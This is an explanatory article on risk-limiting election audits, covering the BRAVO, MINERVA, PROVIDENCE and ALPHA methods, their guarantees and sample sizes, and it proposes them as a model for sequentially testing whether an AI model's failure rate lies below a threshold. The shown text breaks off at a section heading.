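# Risk-limiting election audits as a template for sequential AI evaluation

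## What does a risk-limiting audit promise?

A risk-limiting audit (RLA) checks the announced result of an election. Once machines have counted the paper ballots, officials draw some of those ballots at random and read them by hand. They keep drawing until the ballots give strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never gets strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count settles the election. Before the audit starts, officials choose a risk limit (alpha), often 5%, which is the largest chance that a wrong result survives the audit.

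The method dates from about 2008 and has spread slowly. Radcliffe (2026) reported in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that Texas began its first mandatory RLA that November as a routine step, without any suspicion of error. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, last updated in September 2026, seven states require RLAs and 36 require an older kind of audit.

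An evaluator who has to show that an AI model fails in fewer than, say, 1% of cases has a similar problem. There are too many cases to check, so the evaluator draws a sample and wants to stop as soon as the sample is convincing.

### Why machine counts need checking

Nearly every American vote leaves a paper record, and computers count the votes (Shein and Brown 2021, *Risk-Limiting Audits*). Mistakes can come from voters, election workers, faulty hardware, software bugs or fraud (Stark 2008, *Conservative statistical post-election audits*). In Humboldt County, California, a voting system's database dropped 197 ballots without warning, which Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009, *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*) cite as a reason to check the paper records.

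Counting errors can be large enough to produce the wrong winner. In May 2022, DeKalb County, Georgia, held a primary for a seat on its county commission. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that most election-day scanners were programmed for four candidates although the ballots listed three, which caused the machines to miscount votes for one candidate, Spears. The machine totals that DeKalb County (2022) later analysed gave Spears 41% of the advance votes but under 14% of the votes cast on election day. Officials began a hand count only after a candidate alerted them, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *DeKalb election workers hand count ballots in District 2 commission race*. The hand count changed the outcome, according to the election board's minutes from DeKalb County (2022).

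In Monmouth County, New Jersey, the correction came even later. Voting machines there counted some votes twice in November 2022, and Steve Clayton won a local board seat by 20 votes and took the oath. A court-ordered recount then gave the seat to Jeff Weinstein by four votes (Wildstein, 2023, *Judge orders new candidate seated after ES&S screwup changes outcome*). A check that starts only when somebody notices something odd is unreliable.

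### From fixed percentages to a risk limit

A traditional audit is a routine hand count of a set share of the ballots. California has required hand counts in 1% of each county's precincts since 1965, and most traditional audits sample between 1% and 5% of precincts, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024). The guide describes a traditional audit as a check on whether the tabulators worked, and an RLA as a check on whether the reported outcome is correct.

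A flat-percentage audit cannot settle who won, because its size doesn't depend on how close the contest was. Suppose a contest covers 400 precincts of equal size, the true result is a tie, and the machines report a lead of one percentage point. Switching a tenth of the ballots in just 20 precincts would produce that lead. A 1% audit looks at four precincts and has about an 81% chance of missing all 20 bad ones. Stark states that no flat percentage short of 100% gives high confidence in all circumstances. MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no research into fixed-percentage audits, so the percentages in state law don't seem to have much basis either.

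Statisticians had already tried to do better, mostly by working out how many precincts an audit must sample to have a high chance of finding at least one error if there is enough error to change the winner. This makes sense where the paper and electronic records should match perfectly, because even a single mismatch is then alarming. But people and scanners sometimes disagree about faint or stray marks on hand-marked ballots. Any sizeable audit will find a few such mismatches, and the older methods had no rule for what to do about them.

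In 2008, Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, argued that an audit procedure is incomplete unless it always either confirms the outcome or requires a full recount, with a quantifiable error rate. California's secretary of state had just made the use of electronic voting machines conditional on audits that grow larger as the race gets closer, and Stark knew of no existing method for conducting them. Kenneth Johnson had earlier treated election auditing as a sequential test, in unpublished work that relied on ballot-by-ballot records that voting systems of the time did not supply. But *SOBA* (2011), a paper on audits that preserve ballot secrecy, credits Stark with the first risk-limiting method. Hall and colleagues, including Stark, ran the first four live trials in three California counties during 2008. They describe the goal when an outcome is wrong as having changed from a large chance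 of finding an error to a large chance of a full hand count.

### How an audit proceeds

Officials start from a ballot manifest, which lists where all the ballots are. Lindeman and Stark (2012) give the example of 822 ballots in three batches of 230, 312 and 280. If the random draw produces 254, the auditors fetch the 24th ballot in the second batch. Observers can watch officials roll dice to make a seed, and a public algorithm generates the random numbers from that seed, so anyone can check afterwards that nobody picked the ballots by hand.

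The next step depends on the voting equipment. In a ballot-polling audit, people read the sampled ballots without using the machine's reading of each one, much as a pollster samples voters. In a comparison audit, they compare their hand reading of each sampled ballot or batch with the machine's record of it. They must also check that the machine's records add up to the announced result.

In a close race, an audit that compares each sampled ballot with its machine record needs far fewer ballots than a polling audit. Nearly half the ballots in a polling sample will favour the loser even if the machines made no mistakes, so it takes many ballots to tell 52% from 50%. In a comparison audit, a ballot that matches its record supports the reported result whichever candidate it favours. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's polling method needs 3,860 ballots on average to confirm a winner with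 52% of the vote. Their comparison method needs 120, if there are no invalid votes and the audit finds no discrepancies. For a winner with 60%, the polling figure falls to 120 and the comparison figure to 24.

When the reported winner did win, the number of ballots an audit must check hardly depends on the size of the electorate. Barack Obama reportedly took 61.1% of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that a polling audit could have confirmed the win by checking about 97 of them.

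### What the guarantee says

Stated exactly, the promise is a conditional probability:

P(the audit stops short of a full hand count, given that the reported outcome is wrong) ≤ alpha

The bound holds whatever made the outcome wrong, whether a bug, a misconfigured scanner or fraud. An outcome is wrong if it differs from what an accurate hand count of the paper records would show, so the audit relies on those records being complete and unaltered.

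An RLA cannot overturn a correct outcome, because it can replace the announced winner only after a full hand count. A misleading sample can therefore create extra work for officials, but it cannot unseat the rightful winner. If the announced outcome is wrong, the audit corrects it with a probability of at least 100% minus the risk limit. *SOBA* concludes that, before the audit begins, the chance that the process will end with the right winner is at least that high.

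This promise is easily mistaken for a different claim, that once an audit with a 5% risk limit has stopped, the winner is 95% certain to be right. The Election Assistance Commission's guide makes this mistake when it explains the risk limit. So does a report by DeKalb County (2022) on its audit that November, which says a successful audit would show a less than 5% chance that the declared outcome was wrong.

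The chance that a confirmed winner is wrong depends on both the risk limit and how many reported winners were wrong before the audit, which the audit does not measure. Suppose we audit 1,000 contests at a 5% risk limit, and 10 of them have the wrong reported winner. On average, the audits will confirm at most 0.5 wrong winners along with the 990 correct ones, so at most about 1 in 2,000 confirmed winners is wrong. If 900 of the reported winners are wrong instead, the same audits can confirm up to 45 of them on average, along with the 100 correct ones, and nearly a third of the confirmed winners may be wrong.

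A risk-limiting audit also doesn't promise that the vote totals are exact. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) defines the outcome as the winner or winners, not the precise tally. The Texas audit of 2026 covers a Senate race that James Talarico reportedly won by 12 percentage points. A sample can confirm that Talarico won even if the true margin was 11 or 13 points.

### Who has to prove what

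A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim it rejects only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Stark points out that an election audit could start from either the hypothesis that the reported outcome is right or the hypothesis that it is wrong. Standard testing theory limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, so it makes sense to choose the hypothesis that would do more harm if falsely rejected. Giving the office to the wrong candidate is worse than counting some ballots needlessly. An RLA therefore presumes that the reported outcome is wrong unless the ballots provide strong evidence that it is right. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) still defines risk as the probability of rejecting that null hypothesis when it is true.

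The choice matters most when there is little data. Suppose the machines report 52% for the winner, and an auditor draws ten ballots and finds only four for that candidate. If the auditor starts by assuming the count is correct, this sample gives little reason to reject it, because a candidate with a true 52% share would get four or fewer of ten ballots about a third of the time. The result would stand even though most of the sampled ballots went against the winner. In an RLA, the same ten ballots are not enough evidence to confirm the result, so the auditor draws more.

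If a result is presumed sound, the easiest way to pass an audit is to check very little, but in a risk-limiting audit a small sample can only lead to more checking.

### The same test for an AI model

To apply the idea to AI evaluation, an evaluator needs a defined population of cases, such as all requests of a certain type that a model will receive. The evaluator draws cases at random and judges whether the model's output in each case is a failure. The evaluator must show that the failure rate, which is the share of failures in the whole population, is below a threshold p0.

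| Election audit | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Ballot | Case, with the model's output |
| Vote against the reported winner | Failure |
| Ballot manifest | Definition of the population, and a way to draw from it |
| Hand reading of a ballot | Ground-truth label: the judgement that the evaluation accepts as final |
| Machine's record of a ballot | Automatic grader's verdict on an output |
| Tie | Failure rate exactly at the threshold p0 |
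| Null hypothesis: the reported winner did not win | Null hypothesis: the failure rate is at or above p0 |
| Wrong winner left standing | False pass: certifying a model whose failure rate is at or above p0 |
| Risk limit | Maximum chance of passing a model that should fail |
| Margin | Distance between the failure rate and p0 |
| Full hand count | No obvious equivalent where new cases never run out |

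Most rows carry over as definitions, but there are two differences. First, someone has to choose p0 and defend the choice, whereas a tie is a fact about the votes. Second, most announced election winners did win, so few wrong results reach an audit, but nothing ensures the same for AI models. If developers submit many models that are above the threshold, false passes could make up a large share of all passes even if the risk limit held every time.

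The burden of proof is the same as for ballots. If the threshold is a 1% failure rate, twenty cases without a failure are weak evidence that a model is below it, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce that result 82% of the time. Reducing that probability to under 5% takes 299 cases in a row without a failure.

### Why an ordinary test cannot stop early

A standard test's error rate is valid only when the evaluator chooses the sample size beforehand and looks at the results once. It no longer holds if the evaluator keeps checking and stops as soon as the results look good.

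If the threshold is a 10% failure rate, a model that fails exactly 10% of the time should not pass. An evaluator could check 29 cases and pass the model only if there are no failures, or check 46 and allow at most one failure, 61 and allow at most two, or 76 and allow at most three. Each of these plans is valid when used alone, because it passes this model less than 5% of the time. But if the evaluator tries them in turn on a growing sample and stops at the first one the model passes, the chance of a false pass rises to 7.2% by the second look, 9.0% by the third and 10.3% by the fourth. The chance grows because the test stops when the model passes but continues when it doesn't. If the evaluator can keep adding looks forever, the model is certain to pass eventually.

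Auditors check the evidence repeatedly during an RLA, so the stopping rule has to account for those repeated checks. Stark's 2008 method used a separate significance level for each stage, set so that the overall error probability stayed within alpha. BRAVO, a later ballot-polling design, keeps a single running total of the evidence, which auditors can check after every ballot.

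## How does BRAVO decide when enough ballots have been checked?

BRAVO keeps a running total of the evidence, called the wealth, T. It starts at 1, rises with each sampled vote for the reported winner and falls with each vote for the loser. Auditors stop once T reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 at a 5% risk limit. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) proposed BRAVO as a method that avoids the heavy demands a comparison audit makes on the voting system.

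### The rule, ballot by ballot

Let s be the reported winner's share of the votes that the machines counted for the winner and the loser together. Auditors draw a ballot at random, read it and return it to the pile, so the same ballot can come up again. Then they update the wealth:

- for a vote for the reported winner, multiply T by s/0.5
- for a vote for the loser, multiply T by (1 − s)/0.5
- for anything else, leave T as it is

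If T reaches 1/alpha, the result stands. Officials can also give up on sampling at any point and count every ballot by hand.

Suppose the machines report 55% to 45%. Each vote for the reported winner then multiplies T by 1.1, and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the first five ballots go winner, loser, winner, winner, loser, T moves to 1.1, 0.99, 1.089, 1.198 and 1.078. It has hardly changed, because five ballots are very little evidence about who won. A run of 32 votes in a row for the winner would take T past 20, but a realistic sample contains plenty of votes for the loser. If 600 ballots split 330 to 270, matching the reported shares, T ends at 20.2.

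The word "wealth" comes from gambling. If a gambler starts with $1 and bets on every ballot at even odds, each time staking 10% of their current money on the reported winner, their money always equals T. If the election was a tie, even odds are fair, and turning $1 into $20 would take a lot of luck. The 10% stake matches the reported lead of 10 percentage points. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) shows that this stake makes the money grow fastest in the long run if the reported share is right.

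Statisticians call this rule the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. T is the probability of drawing this exact sequence of votes if the reported share is right, divided by its probability in a tie. If T is 20, the sample is 20 times as likely under a 55–45 result as under a tie. Wald also proved that if the reported share is exactly right, no other test that stays valid at every look needs fewer ballots on average.

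With more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate wealth for each pairing of a reported winner with a reported loser, and the audit lets the outcome stand only if every one of them reaches 1/alpha. Running many tests at once doesn't require a stricter limit on each. If the outcome is wrong, at least one reported loser did at least as well as a reported winner, and the wealth for that pairing has at most an alpha chance of reaching 1/alpha, so the audit has at most an alpha chance of letting a wrong outcome stand.

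### Why the risk stays within the limit

The proof takes two steps. Suppose first that the election was a tie, so that each vote in the sample is equally likely to be for either candidate. The expected multiplier is then

0.5 × s/0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s)/0.5 = s + (1 − s) = 1

If the reported winner actually lost, votes for that candidate turn up less than half the time and the expected multiplier is below 1. So whenever the outcome is wrong, the expected wealth after the next ballot is no higher than the current wealth, whatever the earlier ballots showed.

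The second step is an inequality that Ville published in 1939. Suppose the auditors stop when T reaches 1/alpha or after n ballots, whichever comes first. No rule for when to quit can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the expected wealth when they stop is at most 1. Let q be the chance that they stopped because T had reached 1/alpha. Those cases alone add at least q × 1/alpha to the expected wealth, and the other cases can't bring it back down, because the wealth is never negative. Therefore

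q × 1/alpha ≤ 1, and so q ≤ alpha

This holds for every n, so the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/alpha is also at most alpha. Auditors can therefore check the wealth after every ballot without raising the risk above alpha.

The guarantee holds even if the reported share is inaccurate, because the proof works for any s above one half that the auditors fix before they draw ballots. The same arithmetic can test a model's failure rate, with multipliers built around the threshold p0 instead of one half.

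### How the work grows as the race tightens

The expected sample size follows from logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. In the 55–45 example, a vote for the winner adds 0.0953 to the logarithm of T and a vote for the loser takes away 0.1054. If the reported share is right, the average gain per ballot is

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050

The logarithm must rise from 0 to 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20, which takes about 600 ballots. For a 60–40 result, the average gain is 0.0201, four times as large, so the audit takes about 150 ballots.

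If m is the winner's lead as a fraction of the votes, the average gain is close to m²/2. The expected sample is then about 2 × ln(1/alpha)/m², or 6/m² at a 5% risk limit. The lead enters twice because halving it halves both the stake on each ballot and the edge with which the bets win. Stark simulated 1,000 audits for each of a range of vote shares, and the averages sit close to the formula:

| Winner's share, reported and true | Lead | Multipliers | Formula, 6/m² | Average in simulations |
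|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 points | 1.4 and 0.6 | 38 | 40 |
| 60% | 20 points | 1.2 and 0.8 | 150 | 149 |
| 55% | 10 points | 1.1 and 0.9 | 600 | 598 |
| 52% | 4 points | 1.04 and 0.96 | 3,750 | 3,590 |
| 51% | 2 points | 1.02 and 0.98 | 15,000 | 14,930 |

These are averages, and individual audits vary a lot, so an official who plans for the average will quite often need to check more ballots. For a 55–45 contest at a 10% risk limit, the average is about 470 ballots. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021) calculates that half of these audits finish within 332 ballots, one in ten needs more than 974, and one in a hundred needs more than 2,155.

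Most big contests still need only a small sample. Lindeman and colleagues estimated a median expected sample of 307 ballots across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008. Close contests need many more. In a June 2018 pilot in Orange County, California, the leading candidate for sheriff had fallen short of an outright majority by 1.2% of the vote. Verified Voting (2020) estimated that confirming this would take between 10,000 and 50,000 ballot sheets, even at a lax risk limit of 20%, but the pilot's plan allowed for 1,000.

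### When the reported share is wrong

BRAVO bets on the reported share throughout the audit, and the reported share is almost never exactly right. Suppose the machines report 60% for a candidate who really got 52%. The right person won, so ideally the audit would confirm it. But each sampled vote for the winner multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. The wealth grows only if the winner gets more than about 55% of the sampled votes. With 52%, it typically falls to around 0.3 after 100 ballots and 0.002 after 500.

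A lucky streak of ballots could still bring T to 20 and end the audit early, but Ville's inequality, applied to a suitable power of T, shows that the chance of this is at most 16%. More than four in five such audits would therefore continue until officials had counted every ballot by hand. If the machines had reported the correct 52%, the audit would have needed about 3,600 ballots on average.

Stark cut off the simulated audits at 10 million ballots, and in this case at least one of the 1,000 audits reached that limit. The same happened with a reported share of 70% and a true share of 60%, even though the winner was 20 points ahead. When the reported share is too low, the bets are too small. If the winner got 60% but the machines reported 50.5%, the average sample rises from 149 ballots to 1,529.

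The risk limit holds however wrong the reported share is, so in an election an error adds work but doesn't make the audit less safe. Small errors add little work. When the true share is 54%, betting on 55% raises the average sample from 953 ballots to 1,048. Lindeman and Stark's version of the rule allows for small errors by betting on a share slightly below the reported one, such as 59% instead of 60%. That protects against an error of about a point, but it would barely help the candidate whose true share is 52%. If the machines are wrong by eight points, though, the public should arguably want a full hand count anyway.

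BRAVO can stall even when the winner is 20 points ahead. This waste comes entirely from betting on a fixed number, whereas ALPHA, Stark's later design, updates its bet using the ballots already drawn.

### Why officials draw ballots in rounds

In a statewide audit, officials draw hundreds or thousands of ballots at once and check the wealth after the whole batch has been read. Checking it after every ballot would, in theory, let them finish after reading the fewest ballots. Nobody runs a statewide audit that way because the state would have to pick one ballot, call the county that holds it, wait for someone to find and read it, and then start again.

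Each such round takes time to set up and to coordinate between the state and its counties. Virginia has 133 counties, according to *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022). Based on data from an earlier Rhode Island pilot, retrieving and reading a ballot takes about 75 seconds, or roughly twice as long if someone has to open a new storage box. A large round can save time by taking several ballots from the same box.

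Small rounds also carry a political risk. In a small sample, the true loser can easily come out ahead. The loser's supporters may then celebrate, and when officials announce a second round, it looks as if they are drawing ballots until they get the answer they want. Broadrick and colleagues found that up to one in five simulated audits with small rounds had a misleading sample like this at some point. With a five-point lead, the first round needs 2,163 ballots to reduce the chance of a misleading sample to 1%. They consider such samples a risk to officials' personal safety, given the threats of violence around American elections.

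Choosing the size of a round involves some guesswork. The Orange County plan, which Verified Voting reproduces, calls it "an art, not a science".

BRAVO stays risk-limiting when auditors check the wealth only at the end of each round, but it becomes less efficient. Zagórski and colleagues give an example with a reported share of 75%, a 10% risk limit and rounds of 20 ballots. The wealth passes the required 10 at the 22nd ballot, but it is below 10 again when the round ends at ballot 40, and still below at ballot 60. The audit stops at ballot 80, although it would have stopped at ballot 22 if the auditors had checked the wealth after every ballot.

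One fix is to record the order in which officials drew the ballots, and to stop if the wealth reached the target at any point. In the example, the audit would then end after the second round, with 40 ballots. Ville's inequality allows this, since it bounds the chance of ever reaching the target. But recording the order is extra work, and officials would have to explain why they confirmed a winner on evidence that the later ballots had weakened.

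### How MINERVA and PROVIDENCE recover the loss

MINERVA, an audit designed for rounds, needs only the tally at the end of each one. It compares the probability of getting *at least* the observed number of votes for the winner under the reported share and under a tie, whereas BRAVO compares the probabilities of getting *exactly* that number.

Suppose the reported share is 75%, the risk limit is 10%, and a first round of 50 ballots contains 32 votes for the winner. The probability of exactly 32 votes is 0.0264 if the report is right and 0.0160 in a tie. The ratio is 1.65, below the required 10, so BRAVO continues. MINERVA uses the probability of at least 32 votes, which is 0.9713 if the report is right and 0.0325 in a tie. That ratio is almost 30, so MINERVA stops.

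BRAVO is stricter than necessary here. It would stop only if at least 34 of 50 sampled ballots were for the reported winner, which happens in just 0.8% of tied elections, although the risk limit allows 10%. MINERVA needs at least 31, which happens in about 6% of ties.

MINERVA is risk-limiting because, in each round, the chance of stopping if the election was tied is at most alpha times the chance of stopping if the report is right. Over all the rounds, the chances of stopping if the report is right sum to at most 1, so the total chance of stopping if the election was tied is at most alpha.

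Under this rule, a sample with 31 votes for the winner passes, even though that exact tally is more likely in a tie than if the winner really had the reported 75% of votes. The guarantee still holds because it covers the procedure as a whole, not each sample. ATHENA, a stricter variant, can refuse to stop on such a sample.

MINERVA needs far fewer ballots than BRAVO when officials want to finish in one round. *Minerva* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of ballots needed for a 90% chance of finishing in the first round of an audit of Michigan's 2020 presidential contest, at a 10% risk limit. BRAVO needs 18,161 if auditors apply its test only at the end of the round, and 12,293 if they track the order in which ballots were drawn. MINERVA needs 8,807. Montgomery County, Ohio, used MINERVA in a pilot in May 2020, and the method is now an option in Arlo, the most widely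 used software for these audits.

MINERVA's drawback is that officials must fix the sizes of all the rounds before they start. Nobody has proved that the risk limit holds if they choose the next size after seeing the results so far. A sensible official would want to do this, because a small second round should be enough if the first falls one vote short, but a poor first round calls for a big one.

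PROVIDENCE removes this restriction by multiplying BRAVO's wealth from all the earlier rounds by MINERVA's "at least this many" ratio for the newest round. The audit stops if the product reaches 1/alpha. For every possible tally at the end of the earlier rounds, the probability of reaching that tally and then stopping is at most alpha times as large under a tie as under the reported share. Because this holds for each tally separately, officials can use the current tally to choose the size of the next round.

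Broadrick and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a contest that has a one-point lead and a 10% risk limit. The audit checks 17,272 ballots in the first round and stops if at least 8,725 are for the winner. If the count is 8,724, a standard MINERVA schedule expands the sample to 43,180 ballots, but PROVIDENCE needs only 34,078 for a 90% chance of finishing in the second round. If the count is 8,637, barely more than half, MINERVA has only a 73% chance of finishing in that round with 43,180 ballots, while PROVIDENCE can expand the sample to 58,007 and keep the chance at 90%.

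They also ran 10,000 simulated audits at each of several round sizes for a Virginia presidential contest with a lead of 5.3 points. When each round was large enough to have a 95% chance of ending the audit, BRAVO needed more than twice as many ballots as PROVIDENCE if auditors checked only at the end of the round, and 1.4 times as many if they kept track of the order in which ballots were drawn. PROVIDENCE's advantage is smaller if officials choose the best round size for each method and include the work of organising the rounds. BRAVO's total workload is then about 1.3 times that of PROVIDENCE without the order and 1.1 times with it. The well-known halving therefore comes partly from comparing the methods at round sizes that suit BRAVO badly.

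### The Rhode Island pilot

In February 2022, Rhode Island's Board of Elections tried PROVIDENCE on a November 2021 ballot question about school construction in Portsmouth. The winning side had a reported lead of 25.7 points, and the risk limit was 10%. Officials drew a single round of 140 ballots, which had a 95% chance of being enough.

The sample of 140 ballots was enough for PROVIDENCE, which gave a measured risk of 4.2%. End-of-round BRAVO would have given 36.6%, so the audit would have had to continue. These figures imply that 81 of the ballots, or 58%, were for the winning side, compared with a reported share of 63%. This small chance shortfall was sufficient to put end-of-round BRAVO's measured risk above the limit.

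The officials had recorded the order of the ballots for later analysis, and both awkward cases occurred in it. Applied in that order, BRAVO would have stopped with a measured risk of 5.4%, based on evidence that had weakened by the end of the round. Only 5 of the first 11 ballots were for the winning side, so a first round that small would have pointed to the wrong result.

The pilot is weak evidence for PROVIDENCE in particular, because the audit ended in the first round, where PROVIDENCE's rule is identical to MINERVA's.

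## How does ALPHA learn from the ballots already checked?

ALPHA keeps BRAVO's running wealth and stopping rule, but the bet changes as the audit goes on. Before each draw, the auditors estimate the winner's share from the reported result and the ballots read so far, and use that estimate to set the bet. If the machines reported 60% for the winner but the sample stays near 52%, the bets shrink to the size that suits a 52% share.

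ALPHA can also audit contests that BRAVO can't, because it tests an average of numbers instead of a split between two candidates. The numbers come from SHANGRLA, a framework introduced in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020).

### Turning a contest into averages

An assorter is a rule that gives every ballot a number between 0 and some upper limit. If Alice reportedly beat Bob, a ballot for Alice gets 1, a ballot for Bob gets 0 and any other ballot gets 1/2. Alice won if the average over all the ballots is above 1/2, and otherwise she lost or tied. For example, with 480 ballots for Alice, 420 for Bob and 100 blank, the average is 0.53.

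Ballots get different numbers under other voting rules. Suppose Alice needs more than two-thirds of the valid votes to win. A vote for her gets 3/4, a vote for anyone else gets 0, and an invalid ballot still gets 1/2. If she has exactly two-thirds, the valid votes average 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so she wins only if the average over all ballots is above 1/2. In a Borda count, where voters rank the candidates and each rank earns points, the number depends on how many more points the ballot gives Alice than Bob.

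Instant-runoff voting eliminates candidates one at a time and transfers their votes, so an audit has to check several claims. One type of claim is that candidate A has more first-place votes than candidate B has mentions at any rank, which would mean B cannot have beaten A. A ballot with A in first place gets 1, a ballot that mentions B without putting A first gets 0, and the rest get 1/2. If all the claims are true, the reported winner won. A claim can also be false when the reported winner did win, and the audit will then probably end in an unnecessary full hand count. San Francisco tried SHANGRLA on an instant-runoff contest in a November 2019 pilot.

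Comparison audits work the same way, using numbers that depend on how far the machine's record of a ballot differs from the hand reading. Auditors test the same kind of null hypothesis for every voting rule and type of audit, that the average of a list of numbers is 1/2 or less.

### Why several claims can share one risk limit

A contest with two winners and five losers has ten pairings of a winner with a loser, so the auditors test ten claims, all on the same sample of ballots. Testing many hypotheses usually requires a stricter significance level for each. A researcher who tests 20 useless drugs at the 5% level, with separate data for each, has a 64% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one works.

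SHANGRLA's claims don't need one, for the same reason as BRAVO's pairings: the audit stops early only if the auditors reject *every* null hypothesis. If any claim is false, then

P(reject every null) ≤ P(reject the null for the false claim) ≤ alpha

This argument holds for any number of claims and doesn't need the tests to be independent, which matters because they use the same ballots. If several claims are false, the audit can reach the wrong conclusion only by mistakenly confirming all of them.

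Extra claims can still add work, since the audit lasts as long as its slowest claim takes to confirm. In the workflow of *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021), auditors can drop each claim once they have rejected its null and keep sampling for the rest. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example using the recorded totals for the seat of Waterloo, Ontario, in Canada's 2019 federal election. The claims were that the Liberals beat each of six rivals, and a simulated audit confirmed all six after about 160 of the 63,708 ballots.

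The argument fails if the sample is used to choose the winner. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that a risk-limiting tally, which announces a winner from a partial count, needs a correction. With K claims, each must meet a limit of alpha/K.

### The update rule

ALPHA tests each claim with its own wealth, which starts at 1. After draw j, the auditors update it as follows:

T_j = T_(j−1) × [ (X_j/μ_j) × (η_j − μ_j)/(u − μ_j) + (u − η_j)/(u − μ_j) ]

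- X_j is the assorter's number for the ballot just drawn.
- u is the largest number the assorter can give.
- μ_j (mu) is the average of the ballots still available for draw j if the overall average were exactly 1/2. If officials return each ballot to the pile, it is always 1/2.
- η_j (eta) is the auditors' estimate of the true average, which has to be above μ_j and no higher than u.

In a two-candidate contest with u = 1 and μ_j = 1/2, the bracket simplifies to η_j/0.5 for a vote for the winner and (1 − η_j)/0.5 for a vote for the loser. These are BRAVO's multipliers with η_j in place of the reported share s, so BRAVO is the special case in which the estimate η_j stays fixed at s.

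In the two-thirds contest, u is 3/4. With an estimate of 0.55, a vote for Alice multiplies the wealth by 1.1, a vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.8, and an invalid ballot leaves it unchanged. If Alice has exactly two-thirds of the valid votes, she falls just short of winning. The average multiplier for a valid vote is then 2/3 × 1.1 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair.

The general proof works the same way. If the overall average is exactly 1/2, the expected value of X_j, given everything drawn so far, is μ_j. Putting μ_j in place of X_j turns the bracket into

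(η_j − μ_j)/(u − μ_j) + (u − η_j)/(u − μ_j) = (u − μ_j)/(u − μ_j) = 1

If the overall average is below 1/2, the expected value of X_j is below μ_j and the bracket averages less than 1. So whenever the claim is false, the wealth stays level or falls on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/alpha is again at most alpha. The proof assumes only that the numbers in the list lie between 0 and u.

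ALPHA requires the auditors to fix η_j before they see ballot j. The calculation averages over the possible values of X_j while holding η_j fixed, so η_j can depend on earlier ballots but not on this one. Suppose an auditor cheated by setting η_j to 1 after seeing a vote for the reported winner and to 1/2 after seeing a vote for the loser. The wealth would double with each vote for the reported winner and never fall. Five such votes would take it past 20, so the audit would soon confirm any reported winner, even one who had actually lost.

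Within that restriction, auditors can choose the estimate however they like. Stark notes that they can even switch methods partway, for example by using a constant for the first 100 draws and the sample average after that. A poor choice makes the audit longer, but it can't raise the risk above alpha.

### Drawing each ballot only once

BRAVO's auditors can draw the same ballot twice and learn nothing new. ALPHA also works if they set each ballot aside. The null hypothesis then has to account for what they have already taken out:

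μ_j = (N × μ − sum of the first j − 1 numbers)/(N − j + 1)

Here N is the number of ballots and μ is the average ballot value under the null, 1/2. The numerator is the total value the unchecked ballots would have if the null were true, and the denominator is the number of unchecked ballots.

Take a contest with eight ballots. A tie would mean four votes for the winner, a total of 4. The table follows six draws, with the estimate held at 0.6 to keep the arithmetic simple:

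| Draw | μ_j before the draw | Vote for | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/8 = 0.50 | Winner | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3/7 = 0.43 | Winner | 1.4 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 | Loser | 0.6 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 2/5 = 0.40 | Winner | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | Winner | 2.4 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 0/3 = 0 | Winner | unlimited | unlimited |

If the election were tied, each vote drawn for the reported winner would leave fewer such votes among the remaining ballots, so the next one is stronger evidence against a tie. By the sixth draw, a tied election would have no votes for the reported winner left. A fifth vote for the reported winner therefore proves that they won, and the auditors can stop with two ballots unread.

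Sampling without replacement makes little difference until the sample is a large fraction of the ballots cast. In Stark's simulations at a 5% risk limit, when the winner's reported and true shares were both 55%, BRAVO, which samples with replacement, needed an average of 598 ballots. The same test needed 578 when sampling without replacement from 20,000 ballots. When both shares were 51%, the averages were 14,930 and 7,702.

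### How the estimate moves

The estimate in Stark's simulations treats the reported result as if it were an extra sample of d ballots:

η_j = (d × η_0 + sum of the first j − 1 numbers)/(d + j − 1)

Here η_0 is the reported average. Statisticians call this a shrinkage estimate because it pulls the sample average towards a starting guess. The starting guess has less influence as more ballots are checked.

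Suppose the machines report a share of 60%, the true share is 52%, and d is 100. The first bet uses 60%. If the sample also shows 52%, the estimate drops to 56% after 100 ballots, 54% after 300 and 52.7% after 1,000. Bets on a share above about 54% lose money in the long run here, so the wealth shrinks to about half its starting value over the first 300 ballots, then begins to grow. Under BRAVO, which keeps betting on 60%, the wealth would keep shrinking.

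A smaller d makes the estimate change faster but also makes it noisier. With d = 10, eight votes for the winner in the first ten ballots would raise the estimate from 60% to 70%. With d = 1,000, the estimate in the example needs about 3,000 ballots to fall to 54%. As d grows without limit, ALPHA becomes BRAVO.

Stark calls the estimate "truncated" because it also has to stay within bounds. An unlucky run of votes for the loser could pull it below μ_j, and the auditors would then be betting on the loser. To prevent this, Stark sets a floor slightly above μ_j, at μ_j + c/√(d + j − 1), where c is a constant such as half the distance from 1/2 to the reported average. The gap between the floor and μ_j narrows as the sample grows, so the estimate can still approach a tie if the race is that close. The estimate also can't go above u.

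### The same rule as a bet

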